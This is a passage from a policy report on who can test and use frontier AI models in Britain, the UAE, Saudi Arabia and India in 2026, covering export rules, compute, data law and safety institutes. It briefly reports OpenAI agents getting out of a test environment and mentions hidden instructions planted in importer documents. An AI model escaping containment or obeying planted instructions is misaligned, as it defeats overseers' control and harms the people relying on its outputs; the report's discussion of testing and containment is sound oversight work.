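Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, spoke anonymously, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Neither company had answered ITPro's questions when it published its article.

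The senior official justified the request by saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". British evaluators had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, so the official's claim can be right only if American testers went first each time and left the British enough time to test. With the September models, the British may have had no time left. An institute that gets a model only at launch can still test it, but its findings come too late to affect the release.

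Washington could have had good reasons to test first. American agencies might want the company to fix any flaw they find before a foreign government learns of it, and they know that spies target evaluators. The official gave neither reason, and the request, as Politico described it, did not include a date by which the British would get the models.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request, so developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

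The next day, Narayan said in a London speech that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He said that talks with the American government and the developers, some of them held at a gathering that the King hosted in Scotland, had enabled Britain to "retain" its access. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

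Narayan's speech is good evidence that the institute had models to test in October. The evidence that the White House made a request and then withdrew it is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources and newspaper reports. A minister's remark about working with Washington to keep access fits those reports but does not confirm them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

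### Use without testing, and testing without use

The table separates the two kinds of access for each model and gives the basis for what is known about the British tests.

| Model | Use outside the United States | UK AISI's testing before release | Evidence for the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Limited to partners that Anthropic chose | Yes | UK AISI's published results |
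| Fable 5, June | On general sale for three days, then unavailable until 1 July | Yes | Anthropic and a British minister |
| Mythos 5, June | A few partners, then nobody; foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June | Yes | A British minister |
| Mythos 5.1, September | None at release | No | The UK AISI director's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Public release after the test | Yes | The UK AISI director's letter |
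| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September | Launched on 22 September | Reportedly blocked until American tests were complete | Anonymous sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Not yet widely released | Under way on 12 October | A British minister's speech |

The loss of use in June was more disruptive, but customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or another supplier, and one went to court. A government cannot replace a lost evaluation as easily, because ordinary accounts have the safeguards on. When the White House makes an informal request to a company, a foreign government also has no published order to challenge.

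Testing a model is useful even to a country that cannot use it. The minister in the Lords said that UK AISI's work on Mythos and Fable had helped the government and its National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on their defences. Attackers might obtain such a model, or another developer might build one as capable, and a government that already knows what the model can do has more time to prepare. When Mythos 5.1 came out, the American government had done its own tests of the model and Britain had not.

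Other countries also lose something when the British institute cannot test. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many governments were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In October Britain renewed its AI security partnership with Canada. The two governments plan to exchange evaluation methods and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

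## Gulf compute under American conditions

Narayan's main answer to American restrictions was to secure more chips for Britain. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has taken that approach much further. It has the land, electricity and money for very large data centres, and an agreement with the United States on access to American chips. Computers in the UAE now run OpenAI's models for the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. Hosting these models has done little to help the UAE judge whether they are safe.

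### The campus near Abu Dhabi

The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) warns that people often confuse the campus with Stargate UAE, and reports that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned. At full load for a year, Stargate UAE would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 3 for all the data centres in the UAE in 2025.

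The capacity in operation is much smaller and hard to establish. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A month later, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave 500 megawatts for the first phase, which doesn't match the other figures. By 26 October the builder had not named a date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

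That builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own stakes in it. The Decoder reports that G42 pays for Stargate UAE while OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, so an Emirati company will own the cluster and two American companies will decide day to day what runs on it.

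Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects the finished cluster to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI says the site could also serve users abroad within 2,000 miles, an area it estimates has up to half the world's population. A ministry in a third country that used the service would depend on an American model and American operators on Emirati soil, and would have no say over the model, the operators or the site. EconoTimes reports that G42 has not yet named any overseas customers.

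Hosting data centres has also exposed the UAE to physical attack, a risk that a country renting capacity elsewhere can partly avoid. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six anonymous sources describing a plan in which the first phase would continue with added protection and the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

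### What the controls on the chips check

The US government's main worry about Gulf data centres is that China could get American chips or use them remotely. Reuters reports that, in return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. It is unclear whether cutting ties includes no longer downloading Chinese open-weight models. If it does, the UAE has given up some of the strongest models that a government can test without anyone's permission.

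Four sets of controls guard the chips.

| Control | Who runs it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental assurance agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42, with assurances to both governments | Diversion of technology and access to it |
| Regulated technology environment | G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Who can reach the systems that hold American chips |
| G42's assurance framework, announced in February 2026 | G42, with information for American officials | Tracking of chips and identity of users |
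| Export rule of July 2026 | The US Commerce Department | Which named organisations may receive chips |

The assurance agreement dates from Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. It binds the two companies, which give assurances to their governments, but not the governments themselves. The regulated technology environment is a set of technical and organisational barriers around the machines.

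The February framework was still a statement of intent when G42 announced it. Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, told a congressional committee that it would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). American officials would learn a good deal about who uses Emirati machines, but Helberg's reported remarks do not include any plan to give Emirati officials comparable information about the American models on them.

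Official Emirati descriptions list the same concerns. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* mentions regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments, all to prevent diversion of chips and technology or unauthorised access to them. UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* goes a little further and says the 2025 framework between the two governments sets a standard for securing AI models as well as chips and data. Securing a model means protecting its weights from theft. An auditor could find that nobody had stolen or misused a model and still not know whether it gives dangerous answers to authorised users.

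These controls have some safety value. A check on end users might catch an unknown customer renting thousands of chips to run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But the controls would not help if an approved model used by an approved ministry made a mistake, which is the more ordinary danger for a government that uses AI to assess permits.

### The export rule of July 2026

On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for the most generous exceptions from American export licensing. It also removed the UAE from two groups that mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the military partnership, Emirati help in the war with Iran and the country's own export controls as reasons.

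Many press reports described the result as licence-free trade. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects this: the rule widens the exceptions, but the recipients need the department's approval by name. For advanced chips the department kept the licence requirement for the UAE and then exempted three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
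- G42 and Core42
- eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

The American companies' approval has no end date, but the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless the department gives notice otherwise. To stay approved, the two companies must either become American companies by then or apply for a new approval. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on an application within 30 days, after consulting the State Department and the president's national security adviser.

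Nobody outside the department seems to know what becoming an American company would involve. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake or put the sensitive parts of its business in a separate American-controlled unit. EnterpriseAM cites a September Bloomberg report that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In its statement, G42 stressed its existing American ties and declined to comment on the requirement.

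A majority sale would end Emirati ownership of the buildings and machines, the only layer of Stargate UAE that is Emirati-owned. Under the nationality principle, American law would then reach their owner as well as their operators. If G42 stays Emirati and the department refuses to renew its approval, G42 would again need a licence for each shipment of advanced chips. Chips already installed would presumably keep working, but data centres need new chips every few years, and the plan still has 4 gigawatts to fill. The American companies on the list could go on importing chips for their own use in the UAE, which would shift the balance of the campus further towards them.

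The department judges applicants case by case on American national security and foreign policy interests, including each applicant's ability to comply with export law and its record of doing so. The rule sets no conditions on the models that will run on the chips and does not require anyone to test them. The department has evaluators at hand because it also houses US CAISI, but it evidently regards chip exports and model testing as separate matters. An Emirati agency that gets its chips without a licence receives no test results with them.

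### GPT models in the Abu Dhabi government

In early November 2026 OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organisations announced four agreements, which The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) describes:

- The Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI will turn a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that these can help officials with routine checks before they issue permits and certificates.
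- Adnoc, the state oil company, will use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents, in a project with G42.
- Mubadala, a state investment company, will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments and identify risks, together with G42's subsidiary Inception42.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will promote the use of frontier AI in government, business and education for five years.

The first of these is already in use. Abu Dhabi's agriculture and food safety authority is piloting a system for food imports that uses GPT models on machines in the UAE. Adnoc's agents will also run there, on G42's infrastructure, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). None of the reports names a data centre, so these services may not depend on Stargate UAE.

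A machine in Abu Dhabi must have the model's weights in its memory to answer a question, so a copy of them is in the country. The Emirati government doesn't necessarily control that copy. The announcements do not mention weights, but Stargate UAE was the first partnership under OpenAI's programme for governments, whose customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. Unless Abu Dhabi negotiated an exception, which the parties would probably have advertised, OpenAI controls the weights and decides when to update them, and Emirati officials can't read the model's activations or remove its safeguards to see what it can do.

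They could get some assurance about identity from hardware attestation, which is signed evidence of which software and model a machine is running. Nobody has announced that the Abu Dhabi service uses it.

The service is also hard to match to any outside evaluation. UK AISI tested some of OpenAI's 2026 models before release but reportedly not all of them, and the Abu Dhabi announcements refer only to "GPT models". An official who wanted to consult a British or American report would first have to ask OpenAI which version the ministry uses.

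Even the right report would probably cover cyber-attacks and weapons, not food imports. Someone would need to check whether the machine-readable rules mean the same as the originals in both Arabic and English, and whether the model misses exemptions or follows instructions that an importer has hidden in a document. OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi government have not announced an independent test of this kind. The National does report two protections. Officials keep the final decision, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. Traceability helps officials catch a misapplied rule, but it is less useful when the model has overlooked a rule, because the assessment would not refer to it.

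More is at stake at Adnoc. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* explains that the first system will combine decades of data from thousands of wells into plans for developing whole oilfields, in hours instead of months. In the second system, linked agents will continuously forecast supply, demand and prices and estimate the effect of each decision from production to trading. Adnoc says that human experts will oversee "consequential decisions". It has not said how it will determine which decisions are consequential, or how an expert will check in an hour a plan that used to take a team several months. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July, so a company that connects agents across its operations would also want evidence of how well it can contain them.

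The UAE government will soon need far more of this evidence, because in April 2026 it set a target of using AI agents in half of all government sectors, services and operations within two years.

### Emirati models and Emirati tests

The UAE also builds its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon series, and Core42 has an Arabic model called Jais. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) also lists K2 Think, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The AI minister, Omar Al Olama, presented such models as a service to countries that cannot build their own.

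Unlike the GPT service, Falcon has open weights. The Falcon-H1 family runs from 500 million to 34 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the largest model would take up 34 gigabytes, about an eightieth the size of Kimi K3, so a modest institute could run it on a single advanced chip and test the exact copy that a ministry uses. These models are not at the frontier, where Falcon's developer competed at first before turning to smaller models for particular tasks. They are less likely to have the most dangerous abilities, but many governments will prefer a stronger closed model for difficult work, as Abu Dhabi has just done.

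At a conference in Abu Dhabi in October, Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe (Khaleej Times, *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances*, 2026). He called for independent testing and reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, with closer scrutiny where AI affects hospitals or traffic.

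Al Bannai's definition of sovereignty is also stricter than the published ones. He thinks a country must be able to modify, test and develop the technology, not just own the intellectual property. He said a country that can't control the weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". By that standard the GPT models in the food-import pilot are not sovereign, wherever they run, though Al Bannai didn't draw that conclusion. He said the UAE adopts the best closed models and builds its own open ones. That mixture is sensible for many purposes, but it leaves the closed models untested by Emiratis.

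Al Bannai faces the problem he describes, because he is secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that includes the Technology Innovation Institute. Independent reviewers of Falcon would therefore be reviewing his own organisation. His interviewer asked how checks and balances can work when the state is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. He acknowledged the tension but thought governments could not wait for a perfect formula. The institute is developing AgentGuard, a set of filters meant to stop agents from taking forbidden actions, but he admits the filters will not cover every case.

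G42 also has a testing policy, the *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, published in 2025, which focuses on biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits G42 to stronger security and deployment measures when a model reaches one. G42 also commits to pausing further development if it cannot secure a model adequately. Unlike the chip controls, the policy covers what models can do, but it is voluntary and G42 applies it itself. G42 is now involved in both the Adnoc project and its underlying infrastructure, but there has been no announcement that it will test OpenAI's models under the framework.

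The UAE could have tried to bargain for more. A host country might offer its own data centres for the on-site testing that Charnock and colleagues propose, and one that is paying over $30 billion for a cluster has more influence on OpenAI than most customers. The tests need little computing capacity, but the UAE would need OpenAI's consent, perhaps Washington's, and a skilled team to run them.

### Saudi Arabia and foreign law on Saudi soil

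Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. It builds data centres and develops Arabic models called ALLaM. Like G42, it depends on American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The July 2026 rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain received none of its exemptions.

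The kingdom has proposed something more unusual with regard to data. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another state's records under that other state's law, much as an embassy's premises enjoy immunity. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of essential government registers in case of an attack at home. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to private customers. It has three forms:

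- In a private hub, a foreign government would use a data centre for itself, under an agreement with the kingdom and its own law.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the centre under the law of a foreign state that had made such an agreement.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom had designated, and courts in that state could issue orders about the content.

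Public consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, and the kingdom had not enacted it by the end of that year. Unless it has done so since, no customer can yet rely on these protections.

If the draft became law, a ministry from another country could put its records and a model on Saudi machines and keep its own data protection rules. It would still depend on Riyadh to honour the agreement, because Saudi authorities would control the land, the electricity and the police. An American cloud operator there would also be subject to American law, including any demand under the CLOUD Act. The agreement would decide whose law applied, which usually depends on location, but only for data, because the draft covers only the hosting of content and jurisdiction over it. A guest state that ran a closed American model would still need the developer's permission to test it. The Saudi state might know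 less than usual about what the model was doing, because it would have given up some of its legal authority over the content.

Neither Gulf state appears to have a public body that evaluates frontier models as UK AISI and US CAISI do. Neither was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. The Saudi Data and AI Authority sets data rules and has published ethical principles for AI, but these principles don't provide a measure of what a model can do. In the UAE, Al Bannai's call for independent testing is some evidence of a gap, since a senior official would have little reason to make it if his government already had an institute for that work.

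## India's domestic models, local data and foreign tests

India relies less than the UAE on foreign companies to run its AI computers. Indian companies operate the chips that the government subsidises, and the government also pays Indian developers to build models. But for its hardest security work, the government wanted an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When CERT-In, the government's cyber-response agency, got access in late 2026, it limited what it submitted because the model ran on someone else's servers.

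### Subsidised chips

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) supports compute, models and datasets through the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* lists ₹45.6 billion for compute and ₹19.7 billion for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build applications on.

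Most of the chips belong to private suppliers. The government approves them through bidding and subsidises the hourly price for startups, universities and public bodies. The first approved suppliers included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, all Indian. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* puts the average lowest bid at nearly ₹115 per hour for one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). A minister told parliament that users pay about ₹65 (IANS, 2026), so the subsidy seems to cover more than 40% of the price.

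Officials have given many totals for these chips, and the totals do not all count the same thing.

| Date | GPUs | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 17,300 | Installed chips, out of 34,333 approved |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Chips that suppliers had "onboarded" |
| June 2026 | Over 45,000 | Onboarded chips |
| October 2026 | Over 50,000 | A government estimate that includes a new tender |

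The 2025 figure, from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, shows how far installation can lag behind approval. Spending also lags. According to a parliamentary answer found by veda.ng, an independent analysis site, the Mission's implementing agency had received ₹4 billion, or 3.9 percent of the budget, by February 2026.

A lack of chips probably isn't holding back safety testing. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,231 chips busy for about ten days, though the figure may leave out the hours set aside for the largest model builders. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised suppliers guaranteed use of their GPUs for up to five years, which suggests that Indian demand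 is uncertain. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that suppliers are likely to look for customers abroad as well.

The chips are foreign. Digital India, a government site, says that one country makes most GPUs, and Vaishnaw hopes to see Indian alternatives for inference. If the US restricted chip sales, India would add computing capacity more slowly, but Indian companies could presumably keep running the machines they have.

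### Models from Indian developers

In February 2026, PIB, the government's press office, listed 12 developers chosen from more than 500 proposals. They include Sarvam AI and BharatGen, which is led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. By August the Mission was backing 20 proposals: 12 for large models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and eight for small language models.

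MeitY presented three finished models in November. EKA-1, from the Bengaluru company Socket AI, has 26 billion parameters and supports more than 100 human and programming languages. ZenteiQ trained the two smaller models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, on Google's chips in Google's cloud. The government says researchers, students and innovators can get all three through AIKosh, its repository of models and datasets.

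S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, stressed that the models can run on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. As with Falcon, a ministry that runs EKA-1 this way can test the exact copy it uses. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 26 gigabytes, less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Krishnan presented the new models as useful for specific applications, and EKA-1 is not a substitute for the strongest closed models.

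The Mission's funding terms create a conflict of interest because the state can own shares in developers that its own safety institute would test. In the first phase, the government offered to cover up to 25 percent of a developer's compute costs, with 40 percent of that support as grants and 60 percent in exchange for equity. The UAE has a similar problem with Falcon.

### What the data rules require

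The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which parliament passed in August 2023, allows companies to transfer personal data out of India, but lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. It also leaves stricter sector rules in force. One of the strictest is from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which has required payment companies to store payment data only in India since 2018. They may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy.

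The Act came into effect slowly, and MeitY was still running workshops in November 2026 to prepare organisations for it. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, mention two questions the Act leaves open that matter for testing. One is how far AI systems can comply with the rule that companies may use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. The other is the scope of the research exception. A bank that collected records to make payments would need to know whether it could use them to test a model, even one in its own building.

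Source code and network diagrams are mostly not personal data, so the Act gives little guidance on the material CERT-In handles. The concern with this material is secrecy. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports Krishnan's warning in October that proprietary models carry a risk of data transfer and of "those models learning at the cost of our data". A contract can forbid a developer from training on its customers' data, but an Indian agency cannot inspect the developer's servers to check that it complies.

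### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

MeitY announced the institute in January 2025. The guidelines called it "recently established" that November, and a government explainer listed it among India's new institutions in February 2026. But the ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026, and on 29 July the government said the institute "was being established", according to Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, spoke of its formal constitution as a future step. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that 13 projects already exist under the Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" heading.

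In this hub-and-spoke design, the ministry is at the centre and research institutions and companies across the country do much of the work. The 2024 budget gave Safe and Trusted AI about ₹205 million, or 0.2 percent of the Mission's total. That is less than £2 million, compared with £100 million in public funding for UK AISI.

Ravindran's committee wants a great deal from the institute:

- test AI systems for risks and advise ministries, regulators and companies
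- draft standards, together with the metrics and test methods that go with them
- study emerging risks and gaps in regulation
- train officials, who often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI systems they buy
- represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes

The committee also recommended evaluation datasets that represent Indian conditions, and compute for safety tests. It did not propose a right to test foreign models before release. It favoured relying mainly on existing laws, with voluntary measures for emerging risks, and advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary.

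The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Rudra Chaudhuri, of the think-tank initiative Global Innovation Square, wrote on 1 October that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models that reach Indian users. In Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, he gives four reasons to hurry. India cannot check whether a model suits its own languages and conditions. Its armed forces need tests that do not come from the seller. Other countries and companies are writing standards now, and India has little influence on them without evidence of its own. An Indian institute could also set benchmarks for other developing countries, since tests from London or San Francisco reflect their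 needs poorly.

Chaudhuri doesn't explain how the institute would get access to closed American models. Even Britain's institute, which he considers the most capable, did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September. But this is mainly a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, which need a version without safeguards. To find out whether a model gives an Indian farmer or patient a wrong answer, evaluators need only an ordinary account, good questions and people who can judge the replies. An institute could start this work, which is his first reason for having one, without asking Washington or the developer for anything.

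Others want legal powers as well. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, says in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) that frontier AI needs a regulator that can demand tests and delay a release. India has some bargaining power because industry estimates rank it as Anthropic's second-largest market by use. It could refuse a developer permission to sell, but this would not free a model from American export controls, and neither would the British law that a peer proposed in June.

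The government could also make a safety test a condition of bidding for its AI projects. Vaishnaw said in October that only approved companies would be able to bid for them. He promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

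### Claude Mythos, April to November 2026

In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met Vaishnaw to discuss the threat Mythos Preview posed to banks, and told the Indian Banks' Association to prepare a joint response. In early June a few Indian organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, which does not name them. CERT-In was among the government agencies hoping to join.

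The American directive of 12 June interrupted this. Fable 5 became available in India again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to the original Glasswing participants. On 13 July, Krishnan blamed American export controls for India's lack of access. Washington had formally ended the licence requirement two weeks earlier, so informal coordination between Anthropic and the American government was probably still blocking India's access.

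Krishnan said that CERT-In had meanwhile set up a "sandbox" or "war room" where it used other models to look for vulnerabilities in important code. Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too* quotes him calling the exercise a dry run for when Mythos became available. He estimated that the other models had about 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capability. By November, officials put the figure at 80 to 85 percent, according to Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*.

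These percentages are hard to interpret because officials have not said what they measured. In UK AISI's tests on the simulated corporate network, the older Claude Opus 4.6 got 73 percent as far as Mythos Preview on average, but only Mythos Preview ever took over the whole network. Measured by full takeovers, Opus 4.6 would score zero. A sandbox rated at 60 to 70 percent could find many ordinary flaws and still miss the long chains of attack that made Mythos alarming.

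Krishnan also said that to use Mythos, at least the most sensitive code would have to stay on premises, meaning on machines inside India, and that the government did not want to send it to a foreign cloud. He told NDTV Profit that the models "should be accessible within our borders".

India got access in the autumn, but apparently not on those terms. In early November The Indian Express reported that CERT-In was using Mythos for small, controlled experiments in finding software vulnerabilities. The model runs on third-party servers, and a senior official said the agency was wary of exposing large volumes of government and infrastructure data to a system it has little direct control over, so it uses small datasets and does not let the model scan sensitive systems at length. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* adds that the agency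 works in an isolated environment and expects to widen the tests gradually if they prove useful. The isolation protects other Indian systems from the model, but it doesn't keep the submitted code in India.

The agency had grounds for caution. Source code from a power grid or a bank shows an attacker where to look, especially if the model has just marked the weak points. The CLOUD Act also covers code on an American company's servers. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) deploy Mythos for offensive operations. These reports don't suggest that Anthropic shares its customers' code with the NSA, but an Indian official still has to consider that a foreign intelligence service uses the same supplier. CERT-In had also warned in October of intrusions by AI agents, as Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In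 flagged* (2026) explains.

CERT-In is using Mythos to test Indian software, not evaluating Mythos itself. Its experiments may show how good the model is at finding flaws in Indian code, but they will not show how well the model's safeguards hold.

Some Indian experts want a more dependable arrangement. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer, told Financial Express that India should ask for the treatment American allies get, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Britain's loss of pre-release access in September suggests that even close allies can't count on it. Published rules would still give India something to appeal to.

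### Why realistic tests need sensitive data

CERT-In's problem also applies to safety evaluation. Suppose the ministry of social affairs from the first section were in Delhi. It should test a foreign-hosted model on real benefit applications, with their spelling mistakes, missing pages and mixed languages, to learn whether the model handles them correctly. But those applications would then have to leave the country. If the ministry tests the model on something else instead, it learns less about the service that applicants will use.

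The same conflict arises if a foreign institute does the testing. UK AISI could not judge how a model treats Indian benefit records unless India sent it the records or let its staff work in India.

Small samples do not solve the problem, because they miss rare faults. If a model makes a certain error in a share p of cases, the chance that a test on n cases shows it at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

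Suppose the model wrongly rejects one application in 5,000, perhaps because of an unusual family situation. A test on 500 applications would have about a 10 percent chance of revealing the error, and the ministry would need to test about 15,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent. If the ministry processes a million applications a year, the error would affect about 200 people.

Tests on small samples of software can also miss the many serious vulnerabilities that come from how components work together, for example when one program trusts input that another failed to check. A model given only one of the two programs may find nothing wrong. A clean result from CERT-In's experiments would therefore be weak evidence that the whole system is secure.

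### Keeping the data in India

India can reduce the conflict in several ways, but each has a cost.

Testers can send synthetic data abroad, meaning invented records or programs that resemble the real ones. They can make as many as they need and plant known errors to see whether the model finds them. The main drawback is that synthetic data contain only the difficulties that their makers thought of or that a generator copied from real records. A generator that copies too closely can also reveal real people or real code. Removing names and other identifying details from real records has similar limits, because unusual records are the easiest to recognise and also the most useful for a test.

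The government also has a framework for sharing data to train models. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture lets people share data through digital consent tokens, and on 31 October MeitY released a handbook on using it for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Ravindran's committee had already warned that privacy tools can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks and that the approach can do little about a model's effects after training. The framework would help an Indian developer train a model on hospital records more than it would help an agency test a finished American model.

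Hosting the foreign model in India, as Krishnan wanted, would allow tests on real data without sending them abroad. India probably has enough chips, and Abu Dhabi already runs OpenAI's models this way. But the developer must agree to put a copy of its most valuable product in a foreign data centre, and the American government must allow it. Both have more reason to refuse with Mythos than with an ordinary model, because a thief could use the weights to attack others. The developer would stay in charge of the model, as in Abu Dhabi, so Indian evaluators could test on real data but would get no deeper access to the model unless the contract granted it. India would also want an Indian company to run the machines, to keep the data out of reach of the CLOUD Act.

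Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because an Indian agency can run its own copy on any data it likes. The hardware is affordable even for a very large model. An Nvidia H100 chip, the most common type in the Mission's first round, holds 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter would need at least 35 of them. At ₹115 an hour each, they would cost about ₹680,000 a week, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running.

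UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, so an agency that uses them for defence may face attackers with better tools. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Jaspreet Bindra of the consultancy AI&Beyond warned that Washington might see widespread use of models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen as a geopolitical signal. Companies that switch to open-weight models also have to repeat their performance tests, retrain and get new regulatory certification, and experts told Financial Express that few would switch back quickly.

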